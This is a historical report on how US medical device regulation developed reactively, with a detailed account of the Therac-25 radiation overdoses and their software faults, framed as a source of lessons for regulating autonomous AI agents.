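# What accident-driven medical device software regulation suggests for governing autonomous AI

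## How medical devices came to be regulated, 1938 to 1984

Medical device regulation governs the making and sale of the instruments, machines and implants that clinicians use to diagnose and treat patients, including the software inside them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it. Congress or the FDA usually acted after devices had hurt patients, and years often passed before a manufacturer who ignored a new rule faced any consequence. Governments are now working out rules for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and take actions through tools, with little or no human direction at each step. This report examines how far the history of device regulation predicts that these rules, too, will come only after serious harm, and what could bring them about sooner.

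A government adopts a reactive rule because the kind of harm it addresses has already occurred. An anticipatory rule is in force before any serious harm of that kind. The distinction can be unclear, because a committee may draft a rule before the disaster that leads a legislature to pass it. Four dates make episodes easier to compare: the first harm or warning, the first official action, the day a binding rule took effect, and the day breaking that rule began to have consequences. The time between the last two is the enforcement lag. A statute that only lets an agency write a rule does not set the third date, because there is not yet a rule to break.

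### Devices under the 1938 Act

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 did not cover medical devices. The bills drafted in Congress to replace it in the 1930s treated drugs and devices alike, requiring no review of either before sale. The government would have been able to pursue only products that were "adulterated", for instance through dirty manufacture, or "misbranded", for instance through a label that left out the maker's name. Then, in the winter of 1937 to 1938, elixir sulfanilamide, an effective drug dissolved in the toxic solvent diethylene glycol, killed more than 100 people. Congress responded by adding a requirement that the maker of a new drug give the FDA 60 days to look for safety problems before selling it, according to the legislative history in the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011).

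Because a drug had killed people, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to submit evidence of a new drug's safety to the government before selling it. The Act also brought medical devices under federal law for the first time, but it did not require a similar review for them.

From 1938, the FDA had to pursue each bad device after it was on sale. That was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Most legitimate devices were simple enough that an expert could see whether they worked, as the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975) explained, and the main worry was quackery. But even quack devices were hard to remove this way. One promoter, Dinshah Ghadiali, distributed several thousand "Spectochromes", cabinets in which a 1,000-watt lamp shone through coloured glass, as a treatment for diabetes, cancer,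 tuberculosis and syphilis. The government won a thirty-day trial and a court order, but Ghadiali kept shipping through several more seizures until he was convicted and given a suspended prison sentence on condition that the business stop. Later the FDA spent five years and about half a million dollars getting a slimming aid called the Relaxicisor off the market. It sent electric shocks through the muscles and could aggravate muscular and gastrointestinal disorders.

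By the early 1960s manufacturers were selling heart pacemakers, artificial heart valves and kidney dialysis units under the 1938 law. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, later observed that anyone who understood electronics and the idea of a pacemaker could build and sell one without standardised testing (GAO 1983, *Federal Regulation of Medical Devices*). Because the law's definitions of "drug" and "device" overlapped, the FDA was able to review some devices before sale by classifying them as drugs. In two cases at the end of the 1960s, it persuaded federal courts that products most people would call devices were legally drugs. One was a nylon loop for tying off blood vessels. The agency went on to treat contact lenses, bone cement and pregnancy-test kits as drugs too, but all other devices still went on sale without review.

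### A plan in 1970 and a law in 1976

Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all acknowledged that the FDA needed more power over devices. In 1969 Theodore Cooper, director of the National Heart and Lung Institute, began leading a government study group on what a law should contain. The group, which became known as the Cooper Committee, searched the scientific literature and counted about 10,000 injuries from medical devices, 731 of them fatal according to the Senate committee (GAO later gave the figure as 751). Heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths and pacemakers for 89. Intrauterine contraceptive devices accounted for 8,000 of the injuries but only 10 deaths.

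The committee reported in September 1970 and proposed sorting devices by how dangerous and how novel they were. Some would need clearance before sale, some would have to meet a technical standard, and the rest would be exempt from both. Manufacturers would register with the FDA, keep records, report problems, follow good manufacturing practice and open their factories to inspectors. The report contained most of what Congress enacted six years later.

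The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device, went on sale in late 1970, within months of that report. About two million American women used it. By 1975 doctors and others had reported at least 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages, along with pelvic infections and perforations. Russel Thompson, an army physician, told senators in 1973, "I could take a paperclip and fashion it into an IUD." The law would not have required him to tell the FDA or the patient that the device was untested.

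The Senate passed a device bill on 1 February 1974, but the House did not finish work on it. In January 1975 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the Dalkon Shield. Every witness, including the FDA's commissioner, testified that the bill could have prevented many of the deaths and much of the illness. The Senate passed the bill again that year. The House advanced its own version in March 1976, citing the Shield, pacemaker failures and eye infections after lens implants. President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976.

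The law was passed after the Dalkon Shield scandal, but the plan for it came before. The scandal therefore seems to explain the law's timing much better than its content. The 1970 plan was only partly anticipatory, however. The committee anticipated another harmful device, but it built its case from injuries that had already happened, most of them from intrauterine devices.

The count is also open to doubt. Eight of the 68 specialists GAO interviewed for its 1983 review thought the Cooper report was an unsound basis for legislation. Critics said the committee had not separated injuries that a device caused from injuries that merely involved one, and had not compared the number of incidents with the number of times people used the devices. It had also relied on first-generation valves and pacemakers, which engineers were bound to improve. Cooper told GAO that the study had usefully stimulated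 the debate, and that the final law was more regulatory than the committee had wanted.

### Three classes and two routes to market

The 1976 amendments put every type of device into one of three classes, which run from the lowest risk to the highest.

Class I devices, such as bandages and tongue depressors, need only the "general controls" that apply to all devices, including registration, honest labelling and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as hearing aids and catheters, need more than general controls, and experts know enough about them to write a performance standard, a binding set of requirements for how the device is built and how it must perform. Class III devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, support life, matter greatly to health or carry a potentially unreasonable risk, and too little is known about them to write an adequate standard.

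Congress required premarket approval for Class III devices. The manufacturer submits everything it knows about the device's safety and effectiveness, including clinical studies, and a full description of the device's components, how it works and how it is made. The FDA has 180 days to decide. After approval, the manufacturer must submit any design change to the FDA before making it.

The other route takes its name from section 510(k) of the Act, which requires a manufacturer to notify the FDA at least 90 days before putting a new device on the market. Congress placed any device introduced after May 1976 in Class III unless it was "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on sale. A manufacturer that shows this equivalence receives what is now called 510(k) clearance. To do so, the manufacturer names the older device, states the new device's intended use and supplies evidence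 that the two are equivalent. In the early years, manufacturers generally did not have to describe the new device's components or how they worked.

Clearance also established less than approval. The FDA's lawyers held that finding a device equivalent to an older one did not mean finding it safe and effective, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Policies and the Medical Devices Industry* (1984). The older device might never have had a safety review. Devices already on sale in 1976 could stay on the market until the FDA called for applications for their type, which it was slow to do. Its first list of types for which it intended to demand safety evidence came in September 1983 and included contraceptive intrauterine devices, the product that had done most to get the law passed. This casts some doubt on what the witnesses of 1975 had promised.

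After sale, the law relied on other tools. The FDA could require adverse event reports, which tell the regulator that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could. It could ban a device, order a warning to doctors and patients, or order repair, replacement or refund if a string of conditions held. In its first six years under the law it ordered warnings three times and repair, replacement or refund once. A recall, the removal or correction of products already in use, remained something the agency could recommend but not compel. (Recalls have classes as well, numbered the opposite way: a Class I recall is the most serious kind.)

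### How computers came in through clearance

In May 1987 James Benson, deputy director of the FDA's device centre, told a House subcommittee that reviewing an application for premarket approval took 1,200 staff hours and reviewing a 510(k) submission about 20. The FDA has since told the Institute of Medicine that these figures are out of date, but they describe the choice the agency faced in the 1980s well enough. It was receiving more than 5,000 510(k) submissions and 100 approval applications a year. The Institute estimated that every two products moved from 510(k) review to premarket approval might require another full-time employee. At that rate, requiring approval for all 5,000 would have taken about 2,500 more people, when the entire device programme had 779 staff-years in 1983.

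The FDA interpreted "substantially equivalent" broadly. Between 1976 and 1982 it received 19,431 submissions and found 333, or 1.7 percent, not equivalent. It also let manufacturers claim that a new device was equivalent to a recently cleared one, which had itself been found equivalent to an earlier one, and so on back to a device on sale before the amendments. Critics called this "piggybacking" or "equivalence creep". The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the FDA's own chief counsel's office said the amendments did not authorise it. Even among Class III products, 1,007 entered by equivalence from 1977 to 1982, compared with 128 by approval.

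Many devices acquired computers this way. A manufacturer could replace manual or electromechanical controls with a processor and a program, then claim equivalence to an older machine with the same medical purpose. It is debatable whether Congress meant to allow this. The House committee behind the 1976 law had written that differences in "materials, design, or energy source" should send a device to Class III, and a change from wiring to software looks very much like a difference in design. But the same passage excused differences that did not matter to safety, and a reviewer with 20 hours and no description of the program had little basis for judging whether the software mattered. One device that entered this way was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that came to market in 1983 as a Class II device, according to *FDA* on ComputingCases.org.

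In August 1981 GAO warned the FDA that software in medical devices needed better controls. Its auditors had found 78 cases of potentially unreliable computerised devices, of about 30 different types, in the FDA's own file of voluntary problem reports. The FDA set up a task force, which concluded in January 1982 that software did not present an undue risk at the time but might later, given how fast computers were spreading through medicine. According to GAO's later account, the task force made four recommendations. Three were to wait until resources permitted, while the fourth, to keep monitoring software problems, was to start without delay. Measured by the four dates, device software had a first warning in 1981 and a first official action within about six months, but this produced no binding rule.

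### What the FDA left undone, and why

A House subcommittee complained in 1983 that the FDA had not finished major device classification tasks after six years, though Congress had given it one. By February 1984 the agency had issued final classifications for 944 of 1,725 device types, and it finished the rest in 1988.

The FDA did worse with performance standards. It had assigned about 1,100 device types to Class II, the class for devices that general controls alone could not make acceptably safe. By 1987 it had not issued a standard for any of them. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the agency was, in practice, regulating Class II devices as though they were in Class I.

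The first part of the FDA's defence was that it lacked the resources to write the standards. Mark Novitch, its acting commissioner, told Congress in 1984 that a single standard took roughly 40 staff-years to develop and about 23 more each year to enforce, based on the agency's experience with radiation-emitting products. At that rate, developing 1,100 standards would take 44,000 staff-years, or more than half a century of work for the whole device programme at its 1983 size. The law also required five separate public notices for each standard, and technology kept changing, so some standards would need revision almost as soon as they were finished. By 1982 the FDA was planning to try alternatives first, such as asking manufacturers to fix problems voluntarily or helping to write a consensus standard (a technical standard that a standards body issues and regulators may recognise as a way to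 show compliance).

In 1983, GAO recommended that the FDA look at safety data before clearing the riskier Class II devices. The FDA's parent department refused, saying that Congress had meant 510(k) to be "simply a screening mechanism" and that turning it into a safety review would change the law's design. The department conceded that Congress had not been explicit about what equivalence meant. On standards, however, the FDA's chief counsel thought the law did oblige the agency to write one for every Class II device type eventually, and the agency asked Congress to remove the obligation. The manufacturers' trade association argued that the obligation might not exist.

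Of the 43 outside specialists who gave GAO an opinion on the 1976 law, 24 thought it demanded more regulation than the problems justified, and 11 thought it was about right. Nearly all of those willing to estimate the rate of injury from devices called it slight or very slight, but they were guessing, because no one was collecting the data. GAO had also picked the specialists by judgement, so the figures show only what some well-placed people believed. The FDA similarly argued that many Class II devices were causing no trouble and could do without standards. According to the Institute of Medicine's summary, the House subcommittee replied that an agency without a working system for learning about injuries could not conclude that there were none, and that waiting for a public-health problem before writing a standard went against the law's preventive purpose.

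The argument that the agency lacked resources seems close to decisive for the standards, because the agency could not have delivered what Congress ordered even with several times its staff. The argument is much weaker for the missing reports.

### Eight years to a reporting rule

Congress authorised the FDA to require adverse event reports in May 1976, but manufacturers had no duty under that authority until the agency wrote a regulation, which it first proposed in November 1980. The Reagan administration took office shortly afterwards and pulled the proposal back. In February 1981, a new executive order required agencies to show that a regulation's benefits outweighed its costs, and required the White House budget office to check. The budget office at first disapproved the reporting rule, although it agreed that some mandatory reporting was warranted. Representative Albert Gore, who chaired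 a later hearing on the delay, blamed it on cost-benefit analysis.

A House subcommittee put pressure on the FDA to revive the rule, holding hearings in July 1982 and then issuing a scathing report. The FDA reproposed the rule on 27 May 1983. Novitch sent the final text to Margaret Heckler, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, in March 1984. She had still not signed it on 24 August, when the subcommittee told her it was about to hold another hearing. She signed three days later. The rule took effect in mid-December 1984, eight and a half years after Congress had authorised it.

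From then on, a manufacturer had to tell the FDA whenever it received information reasonably suggesting that one of its devices had caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It also had to report any malfunction likely to cause serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals, where most such events come to light, did not have to report them to anyone.

An audit of conditions just before the rule showed how much that omission mattered. Eleanor Chelimsky (1987), in *Medical Devices*, described the method to Congress on GAO's behalf. The auditors sent questionnaires to a nationally representative sample of 2,038 community hospitals, of which 81 percent returned at least one. They asked staff about their most significant problem during 1984 with one of ten devices, including infusion pumps, anaesthesia machines and replacement heart valves. If a hospital said it had reported the problem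 to an outside organisation, the auditors asked that organisation what it had done with the report. They followed the report from one organisation to the next until they reached the FDA or found where it had stopped.

The answers, scaled up to all such hospitals, gave an estimate of 1,175 problems. Hospitals had reported 51 percent of them to anyone outside. Manufacturers' central files held 12 percent, and the FDA's files held less than 1 percent.

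Hospitals made 83 percent of their reports by word of mouth, often to a sales representative or a regional office that did not forward them, and more than half of the staff did not know that they could write to the FDA directly. More troubling, hospitals were less likely to report a problem to anyone outside if it had injured a patient, and no hospital had reported the one death that the survey found.

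Chelimsky's figure of under 1 percent in this audit is the share of device problems in hospitals that the FDA heard about, though the Institute of Medicine and others often cite it as the share of injuries. Nine percent of the problems involved an injury, and 37 percent could have led to serious injury or death. The auditors had also chosen ten devices that a panel of experts expected to give trouble, so the percentage may not hold for devices in general. Still, hospitals were less inclined to report injuries than other problems, so citing the figure as a share of injuries probably does not overstate how little the FDA knew.

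The department welcomed the audit as a baseline and suggested that the new rule would solve many of the problems. In *Medical Devices* (1986), GAO expected only a slight improvement, because manufacturers can report only the problems they hear about. It proposed that the FDA recruit a representative sample of hospitals to report voluntarily. The department replied that a similar effort in 1980 had failed because it lacked money and willing hospitals.

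Manufacturers' compliance was also poor. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that in any given year since 1985, only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report had done so, although GAO could not establish how many of the rest had anything to report. Perhaps a third of registered manufacturers did not know the rule existed. The FDA had legal sanctions, but its *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History* describes a system that relies on the "goodwill and cooperation" of those it covers. Five years after the rule took effect, enforcement still lagged. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990.

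## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses, 1985 to 1987

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six cancer patients massive overdoses of radiation, and three of them died from the effects. It was one of the computerised machines that had reached hospitals through 510(k) clearance, and its manufacturer was Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, and Clark Turner, an attorney studying for a doctorate in computer science, reconstructed the history from lawsuits, letters and government files.

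### Two beams and one turntable

A medical linear accelerator produces a narrow, intense beam of electrons. For tumours near the skin, the machine aims the beam directly at the patient, and magnets sweep it back and forth to cover a wider area at a safe strength. For deeper tumours, the machine fires the electrons into a target, which gives off X-rays. A cone-shaped filter called a flattener then evens out the X-rays, but it absorbs so much of them that the electron beam has to be about 100 times stronger in X-ray mode than in electron mode.

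The Therac-25 could work in either mode. A rotating turntable moved either the sweeping magnets or the target and flattener into the path of the beam. In a third position, called "field light", a mirror let the operator use ordinary light to see where the beam would fall, and the beam itself was supposed to stay off. If a beam of X-ray strength came on while the turntable was anywhere but the X-ray position, it would reach the patient without passing through the target and flattener. The computer tracked the turntable's position through three small switches.

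AECL built its earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company, CGR. The two firms added a minicomputer to accelerators that already worked without one and kept the usual hardware interlocks, which are independent mechanisms that block a dangerous action whatever the main control system commands. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and chose to replace many of these interlocks with software checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from both older machines.

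In March 1983 AECL analyzed the Therac-25's safety using a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained, even though AECL now relied on the program for much of the machine's safety. They put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at one in 100 billion, and of "Computer selects wrong mode" at four in a billion, without justifying either number. Judging by the stated assumptions, these figures covered only failures of the computer's hardware.

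Eleven hospitals and clinics installed the machine, five in the United States and six in Canada. It often stopped and displayed the word "malfunction" with a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a serious fault the operator had to reset everything, but after a less serious one, called a "treatment pause", she could press "P" to proceed, up to five times. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine stopped about 40 times, apparently because it was giving too little radiation. One operator testified that her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

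### Six overdoses and who knew of them

The doses below are in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body would kill about half the people who received it. The doses below are all estimates, because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different amounts on different machines.

| Date and place | Patient and estimated dose | Who knew, and whom they told | What AECL concluded |
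|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Woman, 61. 15,000 to 20,000 rads. Lost a breast and the use of an arm. | The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the electron beam could come on without being spread. The patient sued in November. The FDA apparently heard nothing until after the Tyler accidents. | Impossible. AECL did not investigate. |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Woman, 40. 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Died of her cancer in November, but would have needed a new hip. | AECL, the FDA and the Canadian regulator all learned of a problem. Other hospitals said nobody told them of an injury. | A turntable switch had probably failed for a moment. |
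| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Woman. Dose unknown, probably much lower than in the 1987 Yakima case. Survived with scarring and minor disability. | The hospital wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986. | Neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury, and there had apparently been no similar cases. |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Man. 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180. Died five months later. | The hospital told AECL, which sent engineers. | An overdose was impossible. The cause might be electrical. AECL said it knew of no other overdoses. |
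| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Man. About 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam. Died on 1 May. | The hospital told AECL at once. The Texas health department told the FDA, and AECL filed its own report on 15 April. | A software fault, once the hospital's physicist had shown how to produce it. |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Man, already terminally ill. 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. Died in April. | AECL investigated, and by 26 January had discussed the accident with the FDA and sent users detailed instructions. | A second, different software fault. |

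AECL told both Yakima and Tyler in early 1986 that it knew of no similar cases, although it had investigated the Hamilton overdose the summer before. Each hospital therefore looked for a local explanation. The Yakima staff X-rayed the first patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin.

The hospitals had no duty to tell the FDA about any of this, but the 1984 reporting rule applied to AECL, which appears to have been required to report both the Marietta lawsuit and the Yakima letter. AECL told the FDA in August 1986 that it had received notice of the lawsuit only that March, and that before then the Marietta physicist, Tim Still, had merely asked "some rather odd questions". But according to the Tyler physicist, Still said that AECL received official notice in November 1985. An FDA memo of October 1986 gives the same month, and its author wondered what the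 agency's position would be if AECL had known of the software problems before the Tyler accidents. Leveson and Turner mention no penalty.

### The microswitch theory

At Hamilton the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", as operators normally did, and the same thing happened again. After five attempts the machine would not continue. The patient described an "electric tingling shock" in her hip.

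AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected that one of the turntable's three microswitches had failed briefly. The switches sent the computer a three-bit code, and the engineers found that one wrong bit could make the turntable's position ambiguous. A locking pin could also extend when the turntable was well out of place, which gave a second false signal. AECL changed the code so that any one switch could fail without making the position ambiguous, and added a software check on whether the turntable was moving.

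AECL then told hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But in its final report to the FDA on the accident, it wrote that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from combining the failure probability of a microswitch, typically one in 100,000, with those of the other interlocks. If a switch had not caused the overdose, even a correct calculation of switch failures would not show how likely another overdose was. They think software probably caused it, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those at Yakima in 1987.

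A Yakima physicist later explained that the staff had ruled out an overdose in their first patient partly because of this claim. The physicist had converted the claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude into 10,000,000 percent.

In September 1985 a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended fitting a potentiometer, which would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked AECL for a similar independent interlock. It also asked that the machine end treatment, rather than pause it, whenever the dose rate was wrong. AECL cut the number of retries allowed after a pause from five to three but did not fit the interlock. Gordon Symonds, the Canadian official who had analysed the machine, said the bureau would have compelled AECL to comply if the Tyler accidents had not changed everyone's priorities.

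The FDA classified AECL's switch repair as a Class II recall, a category for reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm. The category fit poorly, because the injury would have required a hip replacement.

### Eight seconds at Tyler

The Tyler operator was experienced and typed fast. On 21 March 1986 she entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. She corrected it and started the beam. The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient. The first burst had felt to him like hot coffee poured on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second hit him.

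After the same thing happened to another patient three weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and the two of them practised until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer had failed to reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the editing had to be done quickly.

The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two routines running at the same time finish their steps in an unlucky order. It worked like this:

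1. The operator types "x", and the software fills in 25 million electron volts, the only X-ray energy. She presses the return key until the cursor reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard routine records that data entry is complete.
2. The set-up routine reads the X-ray entry, loads the matching beam settings and begins adjusting several magnets that bend the beam. This takes about 8 seconds.
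3. Within those 8 seconds the operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line. The screen now shows electron mode. Another routine reads the new entry and moves the turntable to the electron position.
4. The set-up routine misses the change. It looks for edits only while a marker is on, and the marker goes off after the first magnet, so edits during the remaining magnets have no effect on the beam settings.
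5. After the last magnet, the set-up routine checks whether data entry is complete. The record shows only that the cursor reached the command line at some point, so the machine moves on to its next phase and does not load the beam settings again.
6. The screen shows "beam ready". The operator presses "B", and the beam comes on with X-ray settings while the turntable is in the electron position.

The detectors that measured the dose then saturated and gave a low reading, so the screen showed an underdose. AECL's repair kept the marker on until all the magnets were ready and added a second record of whether the cursor was still on the command line. This explanation relies on AECL's description of its own code, which Leveson and Turner say leaves some questions open.

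The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class arrived, then stopped tripping for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger worked out that beginners made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain editing sequences set off the same fault. But the Therac-20 had independent circuits that kept the beam from turning on.

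The same software error blew fuses on the Therac-20 in Chicago and led to two deaths on the Therac-25. This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in this history. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concluded that the safety of software depends on the system around it. The Therac-20's interlocks worked so well that nobody investigated the blown fuses as a software problem, and AECL had meanwhile carried code from the older machines into one with fewer interlocks.

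### The corrective plan of 1986

AECL reported the Tyler accidents to the FDA on 15 April 1986. The same day, it wrote to hospitals telling them, without explaining why, to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and fix its contacts open with electrical tape.

The FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May. It complained that AECL's letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and told the company to write again. The agency acted under a law on products that emit radiation, which let it demand a corrective action plan and withhold approval until the plan was adequate. Under the medical device law, it could only have recommended a recall.

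AECL's first plan, dated 13 June, had six items. The most important was a new circuit that would shut off the beam, independently of the software, after a single abnormally strong pulse. Until then the machine had needed three high readings in a row to shut off, which took 0.3 seconds. The FDA liked the direction of the plan, but in July it asked AECL to explain how it had developed the software and to provide a documented test plan. AECL replied in September that no single test plan existed, because it had exercised the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". The company's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they pressed him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

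At their first meeting, in August 1986, hospital physicists compared the safety devices they had added themselves. AECL said an interlock the Vancouver clinic had built was redundant, and the users disagreed. They also complained about how little AECL told them. AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours.

AECL revised the plan in November and again in December, when it accepted the FDA's demand that dose faults stop treatment entirely. Meanwhile, hospitals kept treating patients, with the up-arrow key disabled.

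### A counter that returned to zero

On 17 January 1987, an operator at Yakima put the turntable in the field-light position to check a patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have rotated the turntable back for treatment. The beam came on with the mirror still in its path. The display showed no dose, the machine paused after five or six seconds, and the operator pressed "P".

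The software had a check for this situation. While the machine prepared for treatment, a set-up test ran several hundred times and stored a value on each pass. Another routine would then check the turntable unless the value was zero, which meant that the turntable was in the right place.

The programmer could have stored the number 1 on every pass. Instead, the program added 1 to the previous value. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold whole numbers only from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 in a single byte gives 0. If the count started from zero, it ran as follows:

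| Pass | Stored value | Turntable check |
|---|---|---|
| 254 | 254 | Runs |
| 255 | 255 | Runs |
| 256 | 0 | Skipped |
| 257 | 1 | Runs |

The operator had given the "set" command when the value was zero. The software registered no fault and turned on the beam at the full 25 million electron volts, with no target in place and nothing sweeping the beam. If operators gave the command at random moments, roughly one command in 256 would coincide with a zero, so a tester could easily try dozens of times and see nothing wrong. AECL's engineers ran tests, and everything appeared to work perfectly. They spent a week on the hardware before they examined the code. The repair was to store a fixed nonzero value.

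AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this overdose. AECL had still not installed them nine months after Tyler.

### The FDA advises hospitals to stop

On 10 February 1987 the FDA again declared the Therac-25 defective, and this time it asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. Hospitals could still use it, with extreme caution, for patients whose need outweighed the risk. Canada's health department took the same step. AECL passed on the advice on 20 February, and it remained in force until August. The advice to stop came more than nine months after the first finding of a defect, and the sixth patient received his overdose in that interval.

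An internal FDA memo of 18 February explains the change of approach. The director of the radiological products division wrote that it was "impossible" for the device centre "to find all potential failure modes and conditions of the software". AECL had described its latest repair as a simple software fix. The director was not convinced that the software was free of other dangerous errors, and gave two examples the agency already knew about. Some editing keys could start the beam unexpectedly, and if an operator entered a very low dose, the machine silently substituted values from another table. The FDA could reasonably expect the plan to fix the Tyler fault, but it could not be confident in the system as a whole.

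In its notice to AECL, the FDA therefore required a safeguard that did not depend on finding every error, an interlock that would keep the beam off unless the turntable was in the right position. A week before the notice, after talks with the FDA and the users, AECL had announced a turntable interlock, a potentiometer and the single-pulse shutdown. The Hamilton consultant had recommended the potentiometer 17 months earlier.

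It is uncertain how many patients an earlier turntable sensor would have saved. It would very probably have stopped the second Yakima overdose, and the Hamilton overdose too if it had the same cause. At Tyler, the turntable was in the position the operator intended, but the beam was wrong, so the single-pulse shutdown seems to be the more relevant protection.

AECL sent a third revision of the plan in March 1987. The users met again that month with their own lawyers and technical staff, and AECL, the FDA and Canadian regulators also attended. Symonds said they reached a consensus in one day. The physicists ranked the changes they wanted and asked for an independent evaluation of the software. AECL's quality assurance manager said this "might not be possible". He said two outside experts had reviewed the code, but he could not name them.

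The FDA conditionally approved a fourth revision on 26 May and classified the action as a Class I recall, the most serious kind. Even then, an FDA reviewer found that AECL's test results appeared to prove that the editing repair did not work. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

The fifth and final revision, dated 21 July 1987, included the single-pulse shutdown in both hardware and software, the turntable potentiometer, and interlocks to keep the beam off when the turntable was in the wrong position. Any fault in the dose system would now end the treatment, and the operator would have to enter everything again. Intelligible messages replaced the numbered codes. The revision also included 23 smaller software changes.

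AECL finished a new safety analysis in November 1988, more than two years after the Tyler overdoses. An outside consultant inspected the code for the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no path to an error in the parts that controlled beam sweeping and energy, but the code was too complex to give much confidence in that result. AECL decided to add interlocks independent of the computer for both functions and expected to finish installing the hardware by mid-1989.

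### What engineers already knew

Almost all the knowledge needed to prevent these overdoses already existed. Manufacturers of such accelerators had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks, and AECL had sold a machine with them. Leveson and Turner call it a basic engineering principle that no single failure should be able to cause an accident. US military projects already had to log and track hazards. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine had set up a group on computers in radiation therapy in 1979, and GAO had warned the FDA about device software in 1981.

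Leveson and Turner wrote with hindsight, but the Hamilton consultant and the Canadian bureau asked for an independent turntable safeguard in the autumn of 1985, before anyone had found either software fault. They could see, without knowing what was wrong with the program, that the machine should not rely on it alone.

Ed Miller, who directed standards enforcement at the FDA's device centre, pointed out in 1987 that both known faults in the Therac-25 occurred only when an operator acted within a very narrow span of time. The machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident. Testing was unlikely to find every error of that sort, so designers had to ensure that such an error would not cause a catastrophe. Leveson's *Safeware* (1995) describes the underlying mistake as confusing reliability with safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before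 it hurt anyone, and AECL took this as evidence that it was safe.

Methods for analysing software safety were also immature. Leveson and Turner found few published examples even in 1993. AECL could fairly have said in 1983 that nobody had shown it how to include software in a fault tree, but that would not excuse leaving the software out and then relying on the resulting probabilities.

### The argument against blaming a bug

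The official record gives a short explanation. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), compiled from FDA data, lists the cause of the Therac-25 recall as two software defects. (The same entry shows no adverse event report, although AECL had filed one in April 1986. GAO had not verified the FDA's data and had found errors elsewhere in it.)

Leveson and Turner think it is misleading and even dangerous to name a software error as the cause of an accident. That explanation leaves only two remedies, which are to write perfect software, which is impossible, or to keep software out of dangerous machines. Neither is necessary, because a machine can contain software errors and still be safe, as the Therac-20 was. Fixing errors one at a time had also failed in practice. AECL corrected the switches after Hamilton and worked on the editing fault after Tyler, and another overdose followed each time.

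"An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents" names four contributing factors instead of a single main cause: AECL had no procedure for following up accident reports, it removed interlocks because it trusted the software too much, its software engineering was apparently poor, and its risk assessments were unrealistic. The missing interlocks seem to matter most, since adequate interlocks would probably have made the other three factors harmless. But they don't explain why there were six overdoses rather than one or two. AECL's failure to investigate the Marietta overdose and its false assurances to the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler explain that better.

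The two documented faults account for only three of the six overdoses, which is another reason to distrust the simple version. Nobody has established which errors, if any, caused the overdoses at Marietta and Hamilton and the first one at Yakima. Miller thought the Hamilton accident was probably the same as the second one at Yakima, but this remained speculation.

Leveson and Turner were open about the limits of their evidence. There was never an official investigation, according to *Safeware*, and many of their documents are not public, so other researchers cannot easily check them. They had to infer most of what they say about AECL's management and software development from letters and testimony. The programmer left AECL in 1986. Lawyers in one of the lawsuits tried to take the programmer's testimony, but the parties settled first, and none of the AECL employees the lawyers questioned could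 describe the programmer's education or experience. The account may also be a little too favorable to regulators. Leveson and Turner call the FDA's response "impressive" once it became involved, but Miller supplied them with information and reviewed the article, and Symonds reviewed a draft.

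## From recall data to binding design rules, 1987 to 1998

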